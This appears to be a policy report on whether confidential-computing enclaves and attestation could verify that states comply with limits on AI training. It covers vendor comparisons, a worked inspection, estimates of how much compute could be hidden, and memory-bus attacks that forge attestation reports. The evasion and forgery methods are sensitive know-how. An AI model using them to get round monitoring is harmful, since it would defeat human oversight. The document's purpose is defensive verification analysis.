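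The future of Opaque's platform is less certain. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the company's sale in October, while *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) reported that Anthropic was taking on the team and that Opaque was moving to close.

### How the products compare

| | Fortanix | Anjuna Seaglass | Edgeless Systems Contrast | Opaque 3.0 |
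|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU enclaves | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, AWS Nitro | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| NVIDIA GPUs | Hopper and Blackwell | Promised in 2023, missing from the 2025 product list | No GPU values in the manifest | H100 |
| Who checks the reports | Confidential Computing Manager | Policy Manager | Coordinator, which the user checks | Opaque's verifier, on the customer's cluster |
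| Who holds the keys | Data Security Manager | Policy Manager | Coordinator, which derives them from a secret seed | Secrets manager, on the customer's cluster |
| Public source code | Plug-ins in development | None advertised | Yes | TRACE, Agent Manifest and Confidential MCP |
| Reproducible builds | None advertised | None advertised | Yes | None advertised, though TRACE records a program's build history |
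| On premises | Yes | Yes, on AMD servers | Yes | Yes |
| Cut off from the internet | Yes | Yes, for Policy Manager | Needs certificates from chip makers | Not advertised |
| Latest status | New release in October 2026 | New release in July 2026 | Documentation at version 1.16 | Company reported to be closing in October 2026 |

The customer normally runs or chooses the software that checks the reports. A bank has no reason to deceive itself, but a state under inspection might alter the software so that every report passes. An inspector would have to run a separate copy outside the state's control or verify the state's copy. Contrast already allows this second check, because users can attest its Coordinator.

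For an offline installation, somebody has to carry the chip makers' certificates and reference values into the isolated network and replace them before they expire. The inspector would have to check where each delivery came from.

Support for a GPU generation does not guarantee support for every server that uses it. NVIDIA's *Platform and Hardware Requirements* warns that a configuration tested on one GPU generation, physical format or firmware version may not work on another. Large models often need several GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, Confidential Containers can use several GPUs together on Blackwell servers, but Hopper servers need a special mode. An inspector in a data centre with mixed equipment might need to approve and maintain a separate set of hashes for each configuration.

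### An illustration of one inspection

Suppose a state declares that a server runs only an approved inference program, which uses a trained model to answer prompts. The server has an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, and the inspector controls the verifier and the key service. This example, including its shortened hashes, is invented. It combines the key-release steps NVIDIA describes with Edgeless Systems' method for identifying workloads.

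1. The state and the inspector separately build the program from the same source code. Both get a container with the hash `7c1e`. They write a policy that allows only this container, fixes its settings and includes a hash of the approved model. The policy has the hash `52ab`.
2. The inspector enters the approved values in the verifier. They include `52ab` for the policy, `e90d` for the virtual machine's start-up software, the minimum firmware versions and the expected state of the GPU. The state encrypts the model and gives the key to the inspector's key service.
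3. The server switches the GPU to confidential mode and starts the virtual machine. The CPU's security processor measures the start-up software and gets `e90d`. The hypervisor also supplies the policy's hash, which the processor will include in its report.
4. A small program inside the virtual machine, called the guest agent, hashes the policy it has received. It continues only if the result matches the hash from the hypervisor. The guest agent is part of the measured software, so the state cannot change it without changing `e90d`.
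5. The virtual machine asks for the key to the model, and the verifier replies with a new random number, `83f2`. The CPU and GPU each sign a report that answers this challenge.
6. The verifier checks the signatures, the random number, the firmware versions and the GPU's state. It also confirms that the CPU's report contains `e90d` and `52ab`.
7. Everything matches, so the key service sends the key over a secure channel. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory, confirms that its hash matches the one in the policy and starts answering prompts.
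8. The verifier logs the time, the hashes, the identity of the chip and the release of the key. The inspector keeps this log outside the state's data centre.

Suppose the state removes a safety filter from the program. The altered container has the hash `b604`. If the state keeps the approved policy, the guest agent will not start the container because the policy allows only `7c1e`.

The state could write a new policy that allows `b604`, but that policy would have a different hash, say `d3c7`. The CPU would include `d3c7` in its signed report, and the verifier would reject it at step 6. If the hypervisor gave the processor the old hash, `52ab`, while passing the new policy to the virtual machine, the guest agent would detect the mismatch at step 4.

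The state might then remove the check from the guest agent. This would change the start-up measurement, so the verifier would no longer receive `e90d`. An old, valid report would also fail because it would not contain `83f2`. If the state left the program unchanged but switched off the GPU's confidential mode, the GPU's report would show this. To pass all these checks, the state would need a flaw in the approved software or a way to defeat the chips' protection.

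The policy needs to include the model's hash, which is easy to overlook. Without it, the state could encrypt a different model, give the inspector that model's key and load the model into the approved program. The container, the policy and the start-up software would still have the expected hashes, so the inspector could confirm that the right program was running but wouldn't know that it was running the wrong model.

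Refusing to release a key may not stop the state from using the altered program. A commercial customer needs the key because its only copy of the model is encrypted. In an inspection, however, the state or one of its companies may have trained the model and kept an unencrypted copy. The state could load that copy outside the enclave without a key, and the inspector's log would show at most a refused request.

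Attested key release would therefore give an inspector more control over models that a state imports in encrypted form than over models it trains itself. For a domestic model, the process is useful as evidence that the approved program started, but that evidence covers only one moment. The inspector would have to repeat the challenge to confirm that the same virtual machine was still running, and the server could do other work before the virtual machine started or after it stopped.

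### What carries over to inspection

Checking signed reports is the function that transfers most directly to AI verification, because an inspector and a commercial customer perform the same calculation. Fortanix's composite check would be useful for AI servers, where a valid CPU report alone provides little evidence about the GPU. The inspector would still need to control the verifier, and could use Trustee instead of a commercial one.

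The firms' policy tools could also be used for AI verification, with changes to who can approve updates. A treaty might require two or more parties to sign each new list of approved software. Contrast's list of owner keys cannot enforce this, because a single key is enough to approve an update. Adding such a rule looks like ordinary software development, and a state could hire any of these firms to do it.

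Logs need more adaptation. The firms' products can record policy changes, key releases and agents' actions, but an inspector would also need the number of chips, the running time and a copy of the log that the operator cannot delete. TRACE's public registry addresses deletion, but it cannot reveal a job that nobody recorded.

None of the four firms advertises a product that counts all the AI chips in a data centre. Contrast can restrict a deployment to listed chips, but people have to find those chips and read their identifiers first. The firms also don't advertise a way to detect undeclared training, whether it runs outside the enclaves or inside an approved program that does more than its operator admits. They leave inspecting hardware to others, so an inspector who suspected that someone had opened a server or attached a device to its memory would need specialists on site.

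## From one attested server to a whole data centre

A large AI training run can use thousands of GPUs for months. If each enclave held only one GPU, an inspector would have to combine thousands of separate reports. NVIDIA has been raising the number of GPUs that fit in one enclave, but some of the policy literature does not yet reflect this.

### From one GPU to a rack of 72

In February 2024, NVIDIA (2024) formally released the H100's enclave mode, which at the time connected a single GPU to a confidential virtual machine. In April 2025, NVIDIA added Protected PCIe, a mode that puts all eight GPUs of an H100 or H200 server, and the four switches that connect them, into one confidential virtual machine.

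The Blackwell generation also started with one GPU, and in August 2025 NVIDIA (2025) still listed the B200 for single-GPU use only. By May 2026, NVIDIA's reference design for Confidential Containers allowed several B200s to be used together. In July, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gave a limit of eight GPUs for B200 and B300 servers, with encryption on NVLink, the company's fast connection between GPUs. A customer in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reported having working eight-GPU B200 systems.

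The April 2026 survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is therefore wrong to say that GPU enclaves "do not yet support multi-GPU workloads". It takes this claim from an older paper, but Protected PCIe had been out for a year when the survey appeared. The survey is more convincing in its broader argument that enclaves suit small, bounded checks better than a full training run, which may span hundreds or thousands of chips.

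NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a much larger rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform to extend confidential computing across the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain. CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure are among the cloud companies adopting it, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

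NVIDIA also sells Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, and it is less clear that enclaves cover those. The racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, which is built on Arm's processor architecture. A reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* explains that NVIDIA settled Grace's design before Arm had finished its enclave standard. NVIDIA's reference design for Confidential Containers lists only AMD and Intel CPUs, but Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises confidential virtual machines for a product range that includes Grace-based racks. An inspector should probably ask to see a working attestation from such a rack before counting its GPUs as covered.

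Covering a data centre of 10,000 GPUs would take 1,250 eight-GPU servers or 139 Vera Rubin racks of 72 GPUs, each a separate enclave, and a training job would have to pass data between them over a network. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes such transfers as structurally harder in confidential mode but does not measure them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) also leaves them for later work. The inspector would also need evidence that all the enclaves were working on the same declared job.

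### What Fortanix has shown so far

Fortanix has the best-documented GPU support of the four startups. The largest set-up that NVIDIA documents for Fortanix's products is the Dell server with eight RTX Pro 6000 GPUs. The NVIDIA profile specifies single-GPU passthrough, so each virtual machine gets one GPU and the eight GPUs do not share an enclave. In practice, a model would have to fit into one GPU's 96 gigabytes of memory.

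There is less evidence for Fortanix's October 2026 release, which added Confidential Containers. Fortanix says the integration is available now. Frontier Research's *Fortanix Makes Kubernetes AI Earn Its Keys. The Trust Perimeter Just Moved* (2026) reports that Cisco, which includes Fortanix's software in a package for AI data centres, calls it a public preview in its design guide. According to the report, Cisco validated one Intel server with one H100 and one container, and told customers they would need further tests before running the software on several servers or relying on its AI performance.

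Validating the software on one GPU gives a state very little reason to expect it to work on 10,000, though it doesn't show that the software fails on bigger systems.

### The cost of confidential mode

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang timed a large matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delays come from passing commands and data through an encrypted channel between the CPU and the GPU.

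Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode increased the time to send one command to a B200 from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7. They then simulated one step of text generation, which takes about 181 commands. When the CPU sent the commands one at a time, the step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as outside it. When they recorded the sequence in advance and replayed it with a single command, the step took 1.04 times as long.

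Software can therefore matter more than the chip, which helps explain why published results differ so much. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, 2026) found that inference software adapted to confidential mode could cut the added delay to about 1 per cent. With unadapted vLLM, a popular inference program, a single request to a large model took more than twice as long per word fragment.

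| Source | GPUs | Model and task | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, inference | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, inference | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, inference | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several workloads, inference with vLLM | 13–27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Kimi K2.6, inference with vLLM | 30–48% |
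| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | In-house models of 41 and 43 billion parameters, training | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning all weights | 18% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning all weights | 21% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 30% |

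All these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in enclaves, which makes the large losses easier to believe, although Yin and Wang's main results come from single runs. Much of the loss in inference looks fixable, since Yin and Wang recovered 57 per cent of it in one test by changing a single scheduling setting.

Performance losses in training should worry treaty drafters more than they worry measurement teams, because training is the activity an agreement is most likely to limit. Every training test used a single server and found a loss of at least 10 per cent. If a 21 per cent loss carried over to 10,000 GPUs, it would be equivalent to switching off 2,100 of them.

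Uncertainty about the slowdown could also help a state cheat. Suppose confidential mode reduces a job's speed by 10 per cent, but the operator tells the inspector that the reduction is 20 per cent. The job would need only 89 per cent of the declared time, leaving 11 per cent for other work. The inspector could not easily dismiss the higher figure, because honest researchers have made bigger errors. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16 per cent loss on a workload whose true loss was 2 per cent, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a bad state.

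### The approved machine and its neighbours

An attestation describes one deployment, not everything running on the chip. Gloria Z calls this limitation "the gaping hole in this plan". Enclaves cannot inspect each other. A bank that shares a server with strangers wants this isolation, but it also prevents an approved virtual machine from reporting an undeclared one running beside it.

Undeclared work might run on other GPUs in the same server, or on a neighbouring server that nobody has asked for a report.

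NVIDIA's current requirements for Confidential Containers rule out some of these options. The reference design does not support splitting a GPU between virtual machines in confidential mode, so a hidden job outside the approved one could not use the same GPU at the same time. NVIDIA also requires every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. But these are conditions for NVIDIA's support, and a state willing to do without it may find ways around them.

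Other set-ups deliberately let customers share a server. Yin and Wang ran separate customers' confidential workloads side by side on an eight-GPU B300 server, whose GPUs can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight. The host's software controls how the switches connect the GPUs, and the customers' attestations do not cover that software or its routing tables. An operator could provide strong evidence about four of the GPUs without providing any about the other four.

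An inspector who knows that a server has eight GPUs could demand eight GPU reports in answer to the same challenge. This would expose a missing GPU, but only if it was missing at that moment. NVIDIA says that in commercial use, attestation typically happens once, at start-up.

Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported in October that NVIDIA had launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer controls the whole machine, so evidence about it could in principle cover more than one virtual machine. However, NVIDIA specifies that the tenant's host software and administrators must still be trusted, and in an inspection those administrators might work for the company being inspected.

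### How much 1 per cent can hide

Gloria Z gives a rough calculation of what such a gap could allow. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, performs 10^19 operations a second in total. If the operator hides 1 per cent of this, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations a second. It would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI.

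The general formula is

`time = threshold / (number of GPUs × operations per second per GPU × hidden share)`

The table shows how many days it takes to reach 10^24 operations with other fleet sizes and hidden shares, still at 10^15 operations a second per GPU. The fleet of 27,500 GPUs matches a site that NVIDIA is planning with Noetra, although the site's Rubin GPUs should be faster than the table assumes.

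| GPUs | 0.1% hidden | 1% hidden | 10% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,574 days | 1,157 days | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 1,157 days | 116 days | 12 days |
| 27,500 | 421 days | 42 days | 4 days |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 12 days | 1 day |

The assumed speed is reasonable for current chips. Yin and Wang measured 1.57 × 10^15 operations a second on a B300 in confidential mode, using a number format common in AI training. At that rate, 1 per cent of 10,000 GPUs would need 74 days. But they timed a simple multiplication, and a real training job spends part of its time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of the measured speed, the job would take 184 days.

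An inspector may find it more useful to ask how much hidden computing is tolerable. About 32 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^24 operations in a year. Those GPUs would make up 0.32 per cent of a fleet of 10,000 but 0.032 per cent of a fleet of 100,000. A fixed percentage would therefore be a poor standard for a treaty, because it would allow more hidden computing as data centres grew.

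The threshold matters just as much. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An operator could hide about 317 GPUs for a year before crossing that limit. Using it would give inspectors ten times as much room for error, but they would have to accept larger undeclared models.

### Who could supply the missing evidence

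The most direct remedy is to require an attestation from every chip. The chipmaker has to provide the keys and the signed reports. An enclave firm could write the software that sends challenges, compares the answers with a register of chips and raises an alarm when one is missing. The inspector would still have to compile the register on site. This remedy is the closest to what the four startups already sell, but they may have to compete with their own supplier, NVIDIA. *Confidential Compute*, an index of NVIDIA's technical posts, includes a May 2026 introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a product for monitoring large numbers of GPUs.

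The challenges would have to continue after start-up and arrive at random times. Suppose an operator with 10,000 GPUs hides 0.32 per cent of its GPU time, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a year. About 940 random challenges in that year would give the inspector a 95 per cent chance of hitting the hidden work at least once.

This assumes the operator cannot remove the hidden job before the answer is due. Yin and Wang cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model in confidential mode from 287 seconds to 8.4. The operator would also have to start the approved virtual machine, but a deadline of several minutes might still give it enough time.

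A meter on the chip would count every operation, so a verifier would not have to catch a violation as it happened, but only a chipmaker can build one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power. However, engineers designed them for debugging, and an operator can reach them through the firmware. The survey cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper governance features, and another four years before enough chips have them.

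Existing performance counters also conflict with the purpose of an enclave. Gloria Z points out that attackers have used them to extract secrets from confidential virtual machines. For this kind of reason, NVIDIA disables detailed profiling in confidential mode, as Asad and Grunseid found when their measuring tools stopped working. A chipmaker would have to offer a total that is precise enough for an inspector to use but too coarse to reveal secrets to an attacker.

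Power and network meters sit outside the chip, and the inspector would have to install or at least control them. NVIDIA's B300 test capped each GPU at 1,100 watts. At that level, 10,000 GPUs draw 11 megawatts, and a hidden job using 1 per cent of their capacity draws 110 kilowatts, which ordinary changes in workload could easily mask on the main meter. Meters on each server would help if the operator had put the hidden job on 13 servers that were supposed to be idle, but much less if the job had taken 1 per cent of the time on every server.

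Confidential mode should not distort the power readings much, since Asad and Grunseid found that it leaves energy use unchanged or slightly lower. Identifying the type of work is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power and network use. But the operators were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. A 5 per cent error rate is also large compared with a hidden share of 1 per cent.

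Memory challenges test what a GPU has in memory. The inspector asks for a quick calculation on data that should already be there, such as the approved model's weights. If the operator has replaced them with another model's, fetching them back takes too long.

Yin and Wang's measurements suggest that the difference would be large enough to detect. In confidential mode, a B300 read its own memory at 2,879 gigabytes a second but received data from the CPU at only 11 to 34. Reading 100 gigabytes would take about 0.03 seconds if the data were already in the GPU's memory and at least 3 seconds if they had to come from the CPU. An operator could cut the transfer time to 0.2 seconds by keeping a copy on a neighbouring GPU, since Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes a second between GPUs. The inspector should therefore challenge all the GPUs in a server at once.

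The inspector would need to design these challenges, and an enclave firm could build the responding program into the approved software. NVIDIA might have to help with timing, because it restricts the GPU's usual fine-grained timers in confidential mode. If the approved model fills only half the memory, the operator can still cheat by putting a second model in the rest, unless the inspector fills that space with random data.

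Rerunning a random sample of logged jobs, which is also part of Cankaya's design, would catch an operator who exaggerates the slowdown from confidential mode. This works if the inspector compares the computing used as well as the output, and if the second run uses the same hardware and settings. An enclave firm could supply the protected environment for the second run, so the inspector would not need to see the model. The inspector would have to choose the jobs and either control the machines or share control of them with the state.

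Re-execution cannot find an unlogged job, but it makes one harder to hide. The operator has to account for the GPU time somewhere, and re-execution could expose an attempt to cover it by inflating the declared jobs. Gloria Z hopes that combining these methods would force a cheating operator to keep a false story consistent across all of them. Even so, Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

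## When the owner of the machine is the adversary

Random challenges, chip registers and memory tests all depend on signed reports being genuine. In the autumn of 2025, university researchers forged such reports with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to a server. Few people who might attack a bank's cloud workload have that, but a state running its own data centre does.

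### The cloud administrator and the state

A bank that rents an enclave worries mainly about a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. Both work through software. To attach a device to a server's memory, they would also have to get past the building's security. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves, describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. Somebody would have to bring equipment in, fit it to a live machine and take the results out, and any colleague who noticed could report it. The cloud company also has a reason to prevent this, because one exposed theft could drive customers away.

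A party suspected of cheating on an agreement owns the building where the servers are kept and decides who enters. It can leave a server open on a bench for months, and it can buy identical servers and practise tampering with them long before an inspector arrives. It may also employ the guards, and the other staff who might notice the tampering act on its orders.

The state also has a different goal from a thief in a cloud data centre, who wants the customer's data. The state wants to make a false report look true, and for that a single signing key is more useful than a copy of everything in memory.

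The Ritual engineer separates three claims that people often confuse: that the hardware isolates a program, that the report identifies the software, and that someone trustworthy has custody of the machine. Chipmakers provide evidence only for the first two. When the engineer wrote, a TDX report from Google's cloud contained no evidence that the machine was in a Google building. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine at home and get a report that looked the same.

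### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three attacks use an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and the motherboard and can observe or alter the traffic between them.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros that carries out an attack they called Battering RAM. It works on servers with DDR4 memory, an older standard, and affects both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD had added software checks after the same team's 2024 attack, BadRAM. The new device passes those checks because it behaves normally while the server starts. When the attacker later flips a switch, it redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). According to KU Leuven, the attack leaves no trace.

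WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targets DDR4 servers but only observes memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the researchers extracted the key that signs SGX reports. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes under 45 minutes. Intel's own verification software accepted the forged reports. The researchers used one forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on enclaves, and the network sent them its secret seed.

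A month later the group extended the method to DDR5, the memory in more recent servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000; an earlier study had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust in Intel's system, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report. The Ritual engineer notes that one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level.

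AMD's newer Zen 5 processors fared somewhat better. Chuang and colleagues did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, but they did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature was switched on at the time. It stops a hypervisor from viewing encrypted memory but cannot stop a device on the memory bus. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that Intel is more exposed because SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

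| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Effect on memory traffic | Alters it | Observes it | Observes it |
| Main result | Access to protected memory | Intel signing key and forged reports | Intel signing key and forged reports; a program's keys on AMD |

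TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which the machine's owner already has but a cleaner in a cloud data centre would struggle to get. When the attack was disclosed, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory.

### How a forged CPU report vouches for a GPU

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, so they did not need a key from an NVIDIA chip. The CPU's report is supposed to prevent this by tying the GPU's evidence to one virtual machine, but they could forge that report.

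The forgery was tested on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running containers in TDX. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no enclave protection.

This would defeat the earlier inspection if the server had an Intel processor instead of an AMD one. The state could run the altered program `b604` unprotected and sign a report containing the approved values `e90d` and `52ab`. The random number `83f2` would not help, because it only exposes old reports, and this one would be new. Fortanix's composite check would accept the evidence, as would any other verifier that relied on the signatures. None of the four startups could fix this by improving its own software, because the forged report would contain exactly what a genuine one would.

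Sakurai points out that the chipmaker's certificate ties each signing key to the identity of the chip it came from. If an inspector expects a different identity from every server, the state has to steal a key from each server whose reports it wants to forge.

The time needed to extract keys is not much of a barrier. The Ritual engineer says extracting one with TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,250 servers would take one team around 313 hours, or eight working weeks, not counting the time to fit and remove the device. A state that wanted to hide 1 per cent of its computing would need keys from 13 servers, which it could extract in an afternoon.

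### The missing counter

Server processors encrypt each block of memory using a secret key and the block's address. In simplified form:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, data)`

The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer cannot read the data directly but can see when a value recurs. If a location only ever holds a few possible values, the observer may be able to work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Some steps in producing a digital signature use such locations, and Chuang and colleagues recovered Intel's key from a single signing operation.

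Deterministic encryption also helps an attacker who alters memory. If the attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, it decrypts without error, because the encryption formula doesn't depend on when the processor wrote the data.

The cure is to include something that changes with every write, such as a counter:

`ciphertext = E(key, address, counter, data)`

Writing the same data twice now gives two unrelated ciphertexts. If the processor also checks that the counter is current, it can reject an old copy.

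Intel offered similar guarantees in the version of SGX it made for personal computers, which varied the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that the move to servers raised protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte but gave up these guarantees. To provide them, a processor has to store and check a counter for each block of memory, so the overhead grows with the amount of memory protected. Sakurai notes that Intel has since discontinued the older version, partly because of its performance.

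### The chipmakers' replies

Intel and AMD don't dispute the findings, but both say their products were never meant to stop someone with physical access. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it therefore plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, but doesn't change the company's position.

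Intel (2025) also declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. This is consistent with its explanation in 2021, four years before the attacks, that its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data.

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Many buyers would agree. Chuang and colleagues found that several blockchain projects had chosen enclaves so that nobody would need to trust the operator, although the chipmakers had told users in their documentation to rely on the operator for physical security.

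Whoever is right, the exclusion means that Intel and AMD have not committed to keeping the owner out and won't treat it as a defect when the owner gets in. An inspector would use the product in exactly the situation the exclusion covers, so current server enclaves fail the test of withstanding the owner unless something outside the chip protects them.

Intel offers a partial defence. Its fifth-generation Xeons and the performance-core versions of Xeon 6 can attach a short check value to each block of memory and recompute it when they read the block. Intel says this can provide additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

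The processor stores the check values in space that would otherwise hold error-correction codes. This avoids setting aside ordinary memory or using extra bandwidth, but Intel (2026) acknowledges that it leaves less room to repair memory faults and so makes the server less reliable. An operator with thousands of servers therefore has a good commercial reason to leave the feature off. An inspector who wanted it on would have to include it among the required settings.

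Even then, the check only detects changes, so it would not have stopped WireTap or TEE.fail, which used a device that only reads data. According to Intel, the check value is computed from the ciphertext, a value derived from the address, some status bits and a key. These inputs don't include a counter, so an old block replayed with its old check value should still pass. Fortanix's researchers also reported a replay of this general kind to Intel.

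### Where matters stand at the end of 2026

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors through an update. The affected servers will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they remain in use. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future, and Sakurai, writing in September 2026, judged it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

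*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another attack on AMD's attestation keys. Using only software, an attacker can take over the security processor in EPYC Milan chips, an older server generation, and extract the secret seed behind their attestation keys. Someone with the seed should be able to calculate the signing key for any firmware version, including the latest, so a checker could no longer spot a chip with outdated firmware. The paper demonstrates the attack only on Milan chips, which an inspector would be wise to exclude altogether.

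Owners can also attack a virtual machine without opening the case. When the virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables describing the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the virtual machine's kernel runs. The Ritual engineer describes an attack called BadAML, which uses such programs to read and change private memory. Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an AMD server. Intel's TDX firmware can include the tables in its measurements if the operator configures it correctly, so an inspector can at least require that configuration.

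GPUs have a different weakness, because they keep the model unencrypted in their own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that encrypting it would slow every calculation. GPU memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no slot for an interposer, so reaching it would take far more skill than the attacks of 2025 required. A well-funded state laboratory might have that skill.

### Guards, seals and resets

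Since the chip cannot keep its owner out, the most obvious remedy is to guard the machine. This already works fairly well for cloud customers. Intel tells them to find out how their platforms are physically protected, and the Ritual engineer concludes that trusting a data centre's guards is the most practical option.

This remedy depends on the site's operators being honest, so an agreement cannot adopt it unchanged. It could work if the inspector shared control of the site, for example through joint guards, cameras and seals on each server. Occasional visits would not be enough. If extracting a key takes 15 minutes and leaves no trace, an operator could do it during a brief camera failure.

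Guarding a server from the day inspectors arrive also does not help if the state has already stolen its key. The state could remove the interposer, close the case and present a machine that looks untouched. Reports forged with the stolen key would still pass verification.

The SGX factory reset partly solves this problem for Intel's processors. The Ritual engineer says that a reset gives the machine a new identity, so a verifier can reject reports made under the old one. Inspectors could therefore watch the operator reset each Intel server, then immediately seal it and register only its new identity. This would not work for an AMD Milan chip whose seed had leaked, because the seed is stored in fuses that nobody can rewrite.

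The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is a better setting for enclaves, but its host government could still demand access. The Ritual engineer points out that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. The government uses these letters to demand records, and recipients usually may not disclose that they received one. States choosing a neutral site would need to consider the host's laws as carefully as the site's physical security.

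### Certificates of ownership and location

Several companies have responded to the attacks by trying to show who has a machine. Every current server enclave has a chip identifier that appears in its report or in the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation can sign a certificate listing the identifiers of its own machines. A verifier then accepts a report only if it is valid and comes from a listed chip.

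Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, now ships with Intel's attestation software, according to Sakurai, but it covers only Intel chips. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them as the operator. Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs and lets any organisation issue certificates. In tests on Intel machines, it added about 5 milliseconds to each check.

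These certificates stop an outsider from running a workload on a machine at home and claiming that the machine is in a reputable data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the organisation is the state under inspection, its certificate shows only that the state owns the chip, which the inspector already knew.

The mechanism becomes more useful if the inspector issues the certificates. After watching the reset and sealing the server, the inspector could sign its chip identifier, then revoke the certificate if someone broke the seal or a camera failed. The certificate would then mean that the machine was under the inspector's watch. TEE Anchor already lets the issuing organisation revoke certificates without waiting for the chipmaker. Enclave firms already sell software that checks certificates and identifiers, and they could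 probably adapt it easily, though someone would still have to maintain the seals.

Location checks have a similar problem. Data Center Execution Assurance links a confidential virtual machine to a TPM, a security component that records how a computer started. The cloud company certifies that the TPM belongs to one of its sites. This helps a customer who trusts the company but not the software on a particular server. A state that certified its own TPMs would be vouching for itself. TPMs have also had flaws.

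Proof of Cloud is closer to what an agreement needs. Several independent organisations jointly run a register that links chips to their locations, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. When the Ritual engineer assessed it, only the most basic level of checking was in place, in which people visit to confirm that a provider controls the hardware. The planned technical checks and continuous monitoring did not yet exist.

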